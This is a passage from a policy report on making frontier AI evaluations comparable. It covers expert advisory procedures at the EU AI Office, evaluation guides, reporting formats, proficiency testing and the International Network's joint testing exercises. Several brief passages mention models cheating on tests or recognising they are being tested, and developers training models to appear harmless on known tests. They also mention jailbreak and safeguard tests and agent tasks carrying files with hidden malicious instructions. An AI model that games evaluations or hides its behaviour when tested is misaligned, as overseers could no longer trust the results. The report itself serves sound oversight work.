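With a threshold of 37.5, stronger safeguards would be needed under both evaluator A's result of 44 and evaluator B's 57. With a threshold of 75, they would be needed under neither. Experts' disagreement about the threat can therefore matter more than disagreement between evaluators. Publishing only the number 50 hides this, so a regulator should also publish the range of expert estimates.

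The threshold also applies only to the study's protocol. If a later evaluator gives the model a better scaffold or a larger budget, a score of 50 no longer corresponds to a 5% success rate. Experts and evaluators have to set the threshold and the protocol together, and repeat the study when the attackers or the protocol change.

Experts may know more than anyone about the likely number of attackers in this calculation, but the decision to tolerate 10 successful attacks is political. Under the Code of Practice, developers currently make that kind of decision when they set their own risk limits. The AI Office could compare those limits with thresholds from its contracts.

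### From scattered advice to a common position

Experts will disagree about estimates like these, and a regulator needs a fair way to reach a position anyway. It can do so in six steps:

1. **Open call.** The regulator publishes its questions and invites people with relevant experience to apply.
2. **Selection.** It chooses participants by published criteria and makes sure that each risk has both subject experts and evaluators.
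3. **Draft position.** It writes down a specific proposal, because people give more useful comments on a proposed budget or threshold than on a general question.
4. **Comment.** Participants respond, ideally in writing before they meet, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others. Outsiders then get a chance to comment too.
5. **Published reply.** The regulator explains which suggestions it accepted, which it rejected and why.
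6. **Revision.** It updates the position on a fixed date, or earlier if new evidence appears.

The AI Office has used much of this procedure. The July 2026 workshop began with an open call and ended with a published reply from the European Commission. Participants in the January 2027 workshop will be able to comment beforehand.

The Commission also published draft rules for its own evaluations on 12 March 2026 and invited comments on them. In response, the Future of Life Institute (2026) pointed out that outside evaluators usually can't examine a model's internals, which makes their work less rigorous. The final regulation allows the Commission access to model weights, though this may not have been because of the comment.

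The published reply is especially useful for comparability. Suppose half the experts want a token budget of 10 million and half want 50 million. If the regulator announces 30 million without explanation, evaluators can't tell whether the choice reflects evidence, cost or a compromise. Knowing the reasons also lets them judge when the figure has gone out of date.

### Two earlier designs

Researchers proposed more ambitious arrangements before the AI Office built its current ones. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) wanted developers and independent evaluators to join a single international body. They worried that evaluators would duplicate each other's work, keep knowledge to themselves and compete by lowering their standards. Their list of publicly known evaluators, which they did not claim was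 complete, had only six entries in September 2023.

A central consortium would also reduce the number of relationships. With five developers, eight evaluators and four regulators, there are 92 possible relationships between organisations in different groups. If each organisation dealt only with the consortium, there would be 17.

In 2024, Paskov and colleagues proposed a European taskforce of independent researchers. It could sit within the scientific panel or within the Advisory Forum, a broader group that also advises the Commission. Developers would commit to giving the taskforce documents and access to their models.

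| | Consortium (2023) | Taskforce (2024) | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers and independent evaluators | Independent technical experts, with industry members only if it sat in the Advisory Forum | A scientific panel without industry, and separate bodies for governments, evaluators and developers |
| Methods | Sets priorities and produces standards | Publishes standards and updates them, for example every year | Advice from the panel, and procedures that contractors are to write |
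| Approval of evaluators | Accreditation was part of the plan | Vets evaluators and reviews them regularly | The AI Office's provisional scoring system |
| Checks on results | Coordinates the response to dangerous findings | Audits evaluations by developers, the AI Office and third parties | The Commission can test a model itself under certain conditions |

Most pieces of the taskforce now exist in some form, except regular audits of other people's evaluations. This gap matters because an auditor who saw many evaluations would notice if an organisation always used small budgets or reported low scores. The Commission's power to test a single model is a poor substitute for these audits.

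Several organisations now perform the consortium's functions. Governments cooperate through the International Network, which has published guidance on evaluation. The AI Office is a member and ran some of the cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Private evaluators have the AI Evaluator Forum, and developers have the Frontier Model Forum. This separation keeps developers from voting on the standards they must meet, but none of these organisations has the authority to settle disputes between developers and evaluators about methods.

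### Industry influence

Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted developers inside the consortium, which would have given it good information but also an obvious conflict of interest. The Commission has mostly kept developers and experts apart. Industry has no seats on the scientific panel but has some on the Advisory Forum, which has 174 members according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026).

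Excluding industry experts from membership can leave out useful knowledge, since developers' staff often know best how to get the most out of their models. Paskov and colleagues suggest regular ways for these experts to contribute without becoming members. For example, a regulator could ask a developer which scaffold suits its model, then let independent experts decide whether the test should use it.

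### A small circle of experts

Many of these projects involve the same people. José Hernández-Orallo sits on the panel and co-wrote both the consortium proposal and the *Science* article. Siméon Campos also co-wrote both, and his organisation, SaferAI, is part of the CBRN consortium. According to the University of Cambridge, five panel members, including the chair, are current or former members of one research centre.

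The panel also includes Adam Gleave, a founder of FAR.AI, whose consortium is developing the CBRN tests. The independence rules don't obviously cover this case, because they concern ties to AI providers and FAR.AI isn't one. The AI Office has a general duty to manage conflicts of interest, which it could meet here by keeping members out of discussions of their own organisation's work.

None of this is evidence of bad advice, and a new field will always have few experts. The greater risk is that these experts share the same blind spots. If the errors of 60 experts had a correlation of just 0.2, their average estimate would be only about as accurate as that of five independent experts (60 / (1 + 59 × 0.2) ≈ 4.7). The limit of three members per country doesn't prevent shared blind spots, because people from different countries may have trained at the same institute. Specialists from outside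 AI safety, such as hospital microbiologists or bank security staff, would add more independent information than another evaluator.

### Secrecy

Expert review requires developers and evaluators to share confidential information. Bertuzzi reported that peer review of evaluations might intensify AI companies' concerns about confidentiality. Panel members must keep what they learn confidential, but the Commission has announced no comparable rule for the open Network.

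Too much secrecy would also make the results harder to trust. If the Commission's private test gives a developer's model a high score, the developer will want to know whether the tasks were fair. The AI Office could let a few panel members who had no part in writing the test inspect it and publish their judgement. It could also release tasks once it has replaced them.

### Delay

The Commission appointed the panel members almost a year after its call for them. FAR.AI announced that it had won the tender about nine months after the tender opened. The *Science* article came out 14 months after the first workshop. A threshold that took that long to agree on could be out of date by the time evaluators used it.

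Paskov and colleagues warned that conflict-of-interest rules and a need for consensus could slow their taskforce down. They also feared that new standards would burden evaluators and create a false sense of security. But the regulator can publish a provisional method without full agreement and attach the main objections, much as the panel can issue an alert by a simple majority. If the regulator moves too quickly, only insiders may take part. People had little time to apply to the first workshop, which favoured groups that already had suitable published work and were watching for an invitation.

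### The regulator's own staff

Outside experts can't fully make up for a shortage of staff at the AI Office. Most panel members work in academia and have other duties. Contractors can propose a threshold, but officials have to decide whether the reasoning is sound and defend the threshold if a developer objects. If the AI Office couldn't check its contractors' work, it would depend on them instead of on developers.

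*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urges EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including their evaluation results. The signatories argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

If all six lots last three years, as the CBRN contract does, the tender provides only about €3 million a year, compared with £66 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. The comparison is rough, because the tender isn't the AI Office's whole budget and the British institute does much more than develop tests. Still, the AI Office needs at least a few people for each major risk who can rerun a contractor's test and notice when the result depends on a questionable choice.

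## Writing shared methods and reporting formats

An official can question an evaluator's choices only if the evaluator has written them down. When Paskov and colleagues proposed their taskforce in November 2024, no standards for evaluating general-purpose models existed. Governments, companies and researchers have since published several guides, all voluntary. These guides help much more with question sets than with tests of agents.

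### What governments agree on

The guide with the widest government backing comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members met in San Diego in 2025 to find out where they agreed, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of consensus. For example, evaluators should state their objective before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and check the quality of their results even when money is short. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in one language may fail in another.

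Few evaluators would object to any of this, but the members found it harder to agree on details that would limit an evaluator's choices. They did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. They also left open whether every evaluation needs a risk model, though the UK institute begins its own work with one.

The International Network finished its guide in July 2026. It is for outside evaluators, particularly new ones, who run existing tests with automatic scoring.

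### The steps in the guide

Suppose a government asks a new evaluator whether a model knows enough virology to be a concern. The evaluator starts by writing down its objective, because comparing several models may require a different test than judging whether one is dangerous.

It then defines the construct, the specific ability it wants to measure. "Knowledge of virology" is too vague to test, but "ability to answer graduate-level questions about growing viruses" is precise enough, and it limits what the evaluator can claim afterwards. NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, warns that claims often go beyond the construct, for example when people treat accuracy on mathematics problems as proof of mathematical reasoning.

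To choose a test, the evaluator surveys public benchmarks and reads some of the questions. It checks that there are enough questions, that they cover the construct, and that they are neither too easy nor too hard to separate models. It also considers whether the questions have leaked into training data. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), one of the guide's sources, recommends similar checks and adds an analysis of the model's errors. The evaluator should also justify any automatic scoring, because it favours abilities that a machine can grade easily. For example, a test might measure whether a model can recall facts when the concern was whether it could explain a failed experiment.

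The evaluator then designs a protocol that balances comparison between models, resemblance to real use, and cost. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises published advice on cost from France's evaluation institute. Evaluators should first work out which results would change a decision, then start with light tests, as the UK institute does.

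For elicitation, the guide recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. The evaluator explores the model's behaviour on two to five questions, tunes prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the total, and keeps the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. Suppose an evaluator tests each of 20 prompts on 40 tuning questions, and every prompt would score 50% in the long run. If the chance errors are independent, the luckiest prompt will score about 65%. The evaluator can only find out that the extra 15 points were luck by testing that prompt on new questions.

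However, the split makes the final score less precise. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so an evaluator who keeps 20% for the final test has only about 40. For a model that answers 75% correctly, the standard error is 6.8 points on 40 questions, compared with 3.1 on the full set. Two evaluators who each split the questions at random will also report scores on mostly different questions. The International Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and asks evaluators to document their splits, but scores would be easier to compare if everyone used the same split.

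The evaluator runs small batches to catch bugs before the full run. It logs every question, answer and grade, along with the settings and the exact versions of the model and the test code. Shared software such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, handles much of the logging.

Debugging continues throughout. Evaluators read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, and look for signs that the model cheated or recognized that it was being tested. They also check that the provider isn't running a degraded copy of the model, which the guide suggests doing by comparing results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores.

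Five questions are too few for that check. Suppose a model should score 80% but a fault has lowered its score to 60%, and the evaluator becomes suspicious if the model gets two or fewer of the five right. The evaluator would miss the fault about two-thirds of the time. Checking against the developer's score also creates a bias if evaluators look for mistakes only when the two scores disagree, because they will overlook mistakes that happen to make the scores agree.

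### Same scoring, different prompts

The guide's most useful idea for comparability is that evaluators should always score models with the same criteria and graders, but may adapt prompts and settings to each model to find its best performance.

Suppose model X scores 70% with a standard prompt and model Y scores 60%, partly because the prompt leads Y to answer in the wrong format. With a prompt tuned to each model, X scores 72% and Y scores 75%. A company that will use the standard prompt with whichever model it buys should choose X. An agency that wants to know what a skilled attacker could get out of each model should worry more about Y. Both comparisons are fair as long as the evaluator grades X and Y the same way. A more lenient grader for Y could also raise its score, even if its answers were no better.

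Scoring rules are a good candidate for standardisation because they can greatly change a result. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how it scored cheating. A common rule would have removed that difference, whether or not it was the best rule.

Keeping the scoring fixed over several years is harder. If an evaluator uses a language model to grade answers, the company that runs the model may change or retire it. The evaluator could save a sample of old answers and have both the old and new graders mark them, which would show how much of a later change in scores comes from the change of grader.

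Tuned prompts can also make comparisons unfair, because a model tends to score higher when the evaluator works harder on it. An evaluator that spends two weeks tuning prompts for one model and two days for another hasn't compared their best performance. The guide requires a record of each tuning attempt but sets no rule for when to stop. Evaluators could keep the comparison fair by standardising effort instead of prompts, for example by giving each model the same number of prompt variants and hours of expert work.

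### What the guide leaves out

The guide excludes most of the tests that bear directly on frontier risks, including safeguard tests, propensity tests and uplift studies. It refers evaluators elsewhere for problems specific to agents, and it doesn't cover how to build a new test or how to interpret results.

The International Network's choice to start with automated question sets is sensible, because they are likely to be among the first tests a new evaluator runs. But evaluators disagree least on these tests, since changing an agent's scaffold can shift its score much more than rewording the questions shifts the score on a simple question set.

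The omissions limit what a regulator can do with the guide:

- **Agents.** A question set can't show whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack. The guide doesn't say which scaffold to use for this or how many tokens to allow.
- **Safeguards.** Evaluators should record whether safeguards were on and whether they tried to get past them, but the guide has no method for testing how well the safeguards hold.
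- **Tendencies.** Evaluators should report any sign in a model's written reasoning that it suspects a test. They get no method for finding out whether the model would deceive its developer.
- **Uplift.** The guide has no method for finding out whether a model that scores highly on biology questions would help anyone do something dangerous.

In the example, evaluators A and B reported 44 and 57 on a test of cyberattack skills. Both could have followed the guide's general advice to document and justify their settings while using very different ones.

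Some of the gaps may soon get smaller. AISI reports that the members will next work on shared practices, particularly for agents. On 24 November, NIST, the American standards institute, released a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI apparently stands for superintelligence. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

### NIST, RAND and OpenAI

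The International Network based its guide on NIST AI 800-2, an American document written by CAISI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. The draft is for technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and companies that use AI. It covers agents as well as language models and includes a part on analysing and reporting results, whereas the international guide stops before interpretation.

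Much of the science is still in progress. For example, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents the researchers' own recent findings on how reliable AI agents are, which they considered directly relevant to the draft.

Statistics is more settled. In a companion report, AI 800-3, NIST tested a method of estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores, using 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. The method estimates how hard each question is and separates the sources of variation in the scores. It measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing approaches that don't use regression. Evaluators could adopt a method like this without agreeing on what to test.

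RAND's suggestions, from May 2025, are older but cover uplift studies as well as benchmarks, so the international guide refers readers to them. They draw on fields with long experience of experiments on people, such as psychology, economics and biology.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to test the capabilities and safeguards of frontier models, and OpenAI hopes it will inform emerging standards. A regulator writing a standard can use the playbook as evidence, but it can't replace the standard, because OpenAI develops frontier models and has an interest in how others test them.

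| Guidance | Who wrote it | Status | Main coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network's guide | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | Published July 2026 | Automated question sets |
| NIST AI 800-2 | CAISI | Draft, January 2026 | Automated benchmarks for models and agents |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | The American standards institute | Draft, November 2026 | Uplift studies |
| RAND's suggestions | Researchers at a policy institute | Preliminary, May 2025 | Benchmarks and uplift studies |
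| OpenAI's playbook | A frontier developer | Published May 2026 | Outside tests of capabilities and safeguards |
| AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions | Private evaluators | Open letter, 2026 | Access, independence and openness |

None of these documents is binding. The Forum's conditions cover how evaluators work with a developer, so two evaluators could meet all of them and still use different tasks and scoring rules.

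The other documents mostly complement each other, but differ in a few places. The international guide uses the term "capability elicitation" for what NIST AI 800-2 calls "performance optimisation", which could confuse anyone comparing reports. The international guide has evaluators turn off internet access unless the task needs it, so that models can't look up the answers, but the Code of Practice requires signatories to test models with tools like those users will have, which for most users include the internet. An evaluator could satisfy both by running the test with and without internet access, at extra cost.

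People also disagree about how uniform assessments should be. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft on testing AI systems of all kinds, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing an assessment around their own goals. That makes sense for a hospital and a bank that use AI for different purposes, but it wouldn't help a regulator compare two developers' models, because each developer could follow the method correctly and end up with a different test.

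A formal European standard would carry more legal weight than any of this guidance. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard appears. A harmonised standard is one that a recognised European standards body has adopted at the Commission's request. A developer that followed it would be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A good standard would give developers the certainty that Article 55 currently lacks. If the standard were weak, though, it could protect a developer whose tests had missed a serious danger.

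### What a report should contain

A reader comparing two scores needs to know how each evaluator got its result. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's post on disclosure, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, lists five things every evaluator should report: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* adds the tools the system could use and the evaluation harness (the software that runs the test). These items and the records the International Network recommends suggest a minimum set of fields for a shared reporting format.

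| Field | A difference it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Purpose | One evaluator measured typical use and the other an attacker's best result |
| Model | Different versions, providers or safeguards |
| Test | Different releases, subsets or numbers of questions |
| Prompts and settings | Different instructions or levels of reasoning effort |
| Tools and limits | Different scaffolds, token budgets or time limits |
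| Attempts | One counted a single attempt and the other the best of ten |
| Scoring | Different graders, or different rules on refusals, cheating and failed runs |
| Uncertainty | A gap small enough to be chance |
| Access and interests | Only one evaluator saw a version without safeguards, or only one took the developer's money |

The Canadian institute illustrates the value of reporting uncertainty with the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its score on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%. If another model got 87 right, its interval would be about 79% to 92%, so the difference between the two could easily be chance. If the evaluators also shared the result for each question, readers could make a more sensitive comparison by checking where the two models differed.

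With these fields, a regulator could start to investigate the gap between evaluators A and B. If A allowed a million tokens per task and B allowed ten million, a regulator could ask A to repeat the test with B's budget. If the new score stayed close to 44, the regulator would know to look for another cause.

### What evaluators should keep secret

Full disclosure would sometimes be dangerous. A report on jailbreaks could show attackers how to break a model's safeguards, and published test questions on biological weapons might help someone make one. Ordinary test questions endanger nobody, but they may leak into training data if they are published.

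The Canadian institute therefore wants evaluators to be as open as possible by default and to adjust the level of detail to the audience. The public would learn how the evaluators built and checked a dangerous test set, and might see a few artificial examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more under suitable controls. The developer may need the details of a vulnerability to fix it.

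The institute also recommends that evaluators keep part of every test set private so they can detect leaks. If a model scores 80% on the public questions and 60% on the private ones, it may have seen the public ones in training. The comparison works only if both parts are equally difficult, so evaluators should divide the questions at random. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so the institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large share to reduce this risk substantially.

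These reasons for secrecy don't apply to most of the fields in the table, so an evaluator who leaves out a token budget or a confidence interval should have to explain why.

### What Evaluation Cards found

Published results rarely include even the basic settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that collects results from leaderboards and other public sources in a single format. They based the format on 52 papers about evaluation practice and interviewed technical and policy staff about what they needed. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and nearly 102,000 results.

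The tool traces every score to the exact test behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" actually refers to one category of questions in MATH-500, one of several benchmarks with similar names. The tool then shows who reported each score and flags missing settings, poor documentation, and disagreements between sources.

At least one setting needed for a minimal repeat of the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the temperature was missing for 93.9%. For agent tests, where run limits affect results most, the plan and the limits were missing in every case. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation.

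Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outside evaluators did. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator had reported on the same model and benchmark. The outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 (52%) the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. That isn't a general rate of disagreement between evaluators, since organisations may be more likely to repeat a test when a result looks doubtful. The threshold also doesn't account for chance variation, which alone can produce a gap that large on a short test.

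Developers may have reported more settings than the figures suggest, because they may have described some in long documents that the tool didn't process. But a regulator or customer who compares scores on a leaderboard would miss those settings too. The tool shows what is omitted, but it doesn't grade evaluators or set a pass mark. Reuel and colleagues chose this approach because earlier forms, which evaluators had to fill in by hand, were not widely used.

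### The case against standardising early

The most obvious risk is that a standard test goes out of date. Once every leading model scores close to 100%, its scores no longer distinguish them. Standards bodies would struggle to replace it in time. The International Network took 20 months from its founding to publish a guide that mainly covers question sets, and AI 800-2 is apparently still a draft ten months after its release.

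A developer that knows which test a regulator will use can also train its model to do well or appear harmless on it. Training on similar questions may be enough, even if the developer hasn't seen the real ones. The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid approaches encourage this kind of gaming and can limit innovation.

Keeping test questions secret partly solves the problem. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new American programme that will test models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that process images as well as text. A government can update such a test whenever it likes, but other evaluators can't use it, just as they can't use the AI Office's private tests.

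Evaluators who all use a single method also find fewer problems. Suppose each of two evaluators has a 60% chance of finding a certain fault. If they use independent methods, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 84% (1 − 0.4²). If they use the same method and always succeed or fail together, the chance remains 60%. OpenAI lets outside laboratories use their own methods for this kind of work, which it describes as open-ended testing. Requiring every laboratory to use the same method would remove most of the benefit.

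These are good arguments against requiring every evaluator to use the same tasks, prompts and token budget, but they are much weaker against common reporting rules. A rule that evaluators must state their token budget doesn't go out of date when budgets rise, and developers can't train a model to game it. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluation science, good practice and tools to develop alongside longer-term standards, which is compatible with standardising some parts before others.

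Evaluators could spend a few days of an assessment on a shared test that allows comparison, then use the remaining weeks to look for faults with their own methods. This would take some time away from the open-ended work, but much less than a standard for the whole assessment would.

### Fixing reporting and scoring first

A regulator could require a common report format now, agree on scoring rules for each type of test next, and let evaluators choose their own elicitation methods. Evaluators could then keep improving their scaffolds and prompts as models change, and readers could see in the reports what they had done.

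How much common scoring rules would help depends on why evaluators disagree. In the example, competent evaluators' results have a standard deviation of 8 points. Suppose differences in scoring alone would produce a standard deviation of 4 points. Since the variances of independent sources add, elicitation accounts for the remaining √(8² − 4²), or about 6.9 points. Common scoring rules would then reduce the spread only from 8 points to 6.9, and raise the probability that B's model is above the threshold of 50 from 78% to 81%. If the two contributions were swapped, the rules would reduce the spread to 4 points and raise the probability to 89%.

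Nobody can say which case is closer to the truth while almost all published agent tests leave out the limits used. That is the best reason to begin with reporting. Once hundreds of reports include the scaffold, budget and scoring rule, researchers can estimate how much each one affects the results and decide which to standardise. They would still need to test the same model repeatedly to separate these effects properly, because evaluators with large budgets may also have better scaffolds.

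If the rules leave elicitation completely open, a developer can still look for a method that gives a low score, and the report will disclose the weak method without correcting it. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting a minimum, such as a token budget and a number of prompt variants, and letting evaluators exceed it. The minimum should have an expiry date so that regulators update it for new models.

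The reporting format can be short and still leave room for unusual tests. CAISI has published a report template, and much of the information needed is already in evaluators' logs, so software could fill in many of the fields. Agreement on scoring will take longer, but evaluators could start with the rules that apply to almost every test: how to count refusals, cheating, crashed runs and repeated attempts. Where they can't agree on one rule, they could publish the score under each rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

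The main obstacle is that reporting is voluntary. A developer that publishes its evaluation settings gives critics more to attack than one that publishes only a score, so careful companies have a reason to say less. The AI Office could remove that disadvantage by asking all developers to fill in the same fields in the documents they already have to provide, and by requesting more information when a field is left blank without explanation.

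## Testing whether evaluators agree

Two evaluators can follow the same written method and still get different scores. If the method uses the model's final answer, each team has to decide what to do when the model gives two, and each writes its own code for that case. A team can also make a mistake that it can't detect from its own results.

Laboratories have the same problem, and they deal with it by having several labs measure the same thing and comparing the results. The international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires them to join proficiency tests or other comparisons, according to *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2024), a leaflet from Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry.

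### How a proficiency test works

Suppose an organiser wants to know whether laboratories can measure lead in drinking water.

1. The organiser prepares one batch of water and sends every laboratory a bottle of it. The batch has to be uniform and stable, as LabRulez, a website for laboratory staff, explains in its copy of Eurachem's text. Otherwise the laboratories would be measuring different things.
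2. Every laboratory gets the same instructions, including the deadline and the units for the result.
3. Each laboratory measures its sample separately, without seeing anyone else's result.
4. The organiser compares the results with a reference value, using criteria it fixed beforehand.
5. Laboratories with unusual results look for the cause and correct it. VSL's *Why Proficiency Testing Is Essential in a Data-Driven World* describes the detailed report that participants get, which helps them tell normal variation from a fault in their calibration, method or handling of the sample.

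### The z-score

The usual measure of performance is the z-score:

z = (x − X) / s

Here x is the evaluator's result, X is the reference value and s is the accepted spread, or how far a competent evaluator's result typically falls from X. Suppose X is 52 and s is 6.

| Result | Calculation | z | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | (49 − 52) / 6 | −0.5 | Satisfactory |
| 55 | (55 − 52) / 6 | 0.5 | Satisfactory |
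| 71 | (71 − 52) / 6 | 3.2 | Action needed |

Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment* gives the limits from the statistical standard ISO 13528:2022: a score of up to 2 in either direction is acceptable, a score between 2 and 3 is a warning, and a score of 3 or more is unacceptable. If results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s, a competent laboratory will score beyond 2 in either direction about 5% of the time by chance. With eight competent participants, there is a 31% chance that at least one gets a warning or worse.

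The verdicts depend heavily on s. Take the earlier example, in which evaluator A reported 44 and evaluator B reported 57, and use their average of 50.5 as the reference value. If s is 8, the current spread between competent evaluators in the example, their scores are −0.8 and 0.8. Both pass, even though they put the model on opposite sides of the threshold of 50. If s is 3, the scores are −2.2 and 2.2, and both get a warning. A regulator should therefore base s on the precision it needs for its decisions, because an s based on the current spread would pass evaluators who disagree as much as usual.

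The organiser also has to choose X. It may know the value in advance, for example because it added a measured amount of lead to the water, or it may calculate X from the participants' results. Calculating it is risky in a small group because one outlier can shift the average substantially. The average of 49, 55 and 71 is 58.3, and using that as X would reduce the z-score of the highest result from 3.2 to 2.1, so that result would get only a warning.

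### The joint exercises

The closest equivalent in AI is a series of three joint exercises by the International Network, the group of government institutes that later wrote the best practice guide.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mathematics, reading and languages | Safeguards in ten languages; cyberattack skills | Agents: data leaks and fraud in nine languages; cyberattack skills |
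| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four anonymous models, two for each subject |
| Who ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, UK | Singapore, France, South Korea, UK, Australia, EU AI Office |
| Largest reported disagreement | 9.4 points between institutes | Human and automatic graders differed on 18.9% of answers in one language | Human and automatic graders differed on 41% of tasks in one language |

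#### The pilot

The November 2024 pilot is the best evidence of how much competent institutes' results differ, because it gives each institute's score for the same model on the same tests. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (since renamed), describes the pilot, in which American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The teams met weekly and wrote down their settings.

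| Institute | GSM8K (school mathematics) | SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% at first, 96.2% after debugging | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but their scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that the scores differed because their software extracted answers from the model's output in different ways and they had set different token limits. After they aligned both, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

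On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately chose different prompts. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave basic ones. The 9.4-point gap between the American and British scores resulted from these choices, so the teams had no error to fix. They discussed the trade-offs between the methods and looked at the range of scores that different prompts produced.

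Both tests were easy for the model, as the institutes acknowledged, and neither involved an agent. Three expert teams differed by more than 6 points on school mathematics without meaning to, so larger gaps are likely on agent tasks, which have many more settings.

#### Ten languages

In February 2025, the Network tested whether safeguards hold in languages from French to Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and a third model graded the answers. Institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and elsewhere checked the grades in languages they knew.

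The automatic grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the automatic grader accepted a harmful answer because it began with a warning. On 400 Japanese prompts, human graders judged 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, and the automatic grader accepted 40 of them. It never rejected an answer that the humans had accepted.

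The human graders weren't a perfect reference either. French and English graders sometimes judged equivalent answers differently, and a Korean reviewer changed their mind on a second reading. Graders could also see the automatic verdict while they worked, which may have made them agree with it more often.

Japan and Australia reran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing environment would change the results. This was the part of the exercise most like a proficiency test, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), doesn't report how much their scores differed from Singapore's.

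The UK led a separate cybersecurity strand, in which it tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a French benchmark. Members had learned from the pilot and agreed on prompts and software at the start, so they didn't have to reconcile their results afterwards.

#### Agents

The July 2025 exercise covered agents and was the Network's largest. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks such as obtaining a fake passport, which an agent should refuse, and ordinary errands involving a file with hidden malicious instructions. This time, organisers kept the automatic verdicts off the human graders' sheets.

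UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* compared the grades of two models with those of humans. The models disagreed with the humans on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, and on up to 36% and 41% in individual languages. In some cases, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Humans counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some automatic graders passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

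For the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models on Cybench and on InterCode, which has 79 easier challenges. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens, then each varied different settings. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit barely helped. Both models were fairly weak, so this result is consistent with AISI's later finding that extra tokens produce large gains in stronger models.

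The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. One model solved roughly two-thirds of the InterCode tasks but about a tenth of the Cybench tasks. A higher temperature also worsened the performance of one of the two models, but it is unclear which, because Seah and colleagues name one in their analysis and the other in their key findings.

This design shows which settings matter but reveals little about whether the three institutes would have obtained the same score independently. UK AISI's summary gives pooled results and no score for each institute.

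#### None since July 2025

The Network doesn't appear to have published a joint exercise in 2026. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) examined what each institute did in the three exercises and found no joint exercise after July 2025. AISI also mentioned no new exercise in its account of the members' July 2026 meeting in Seoul.

Adan and colleagues also found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them. This division of work is efficient, but an institute that only translates or grades can't find out whether its own test set-up works.

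### Repeatability, agreement and accuracy

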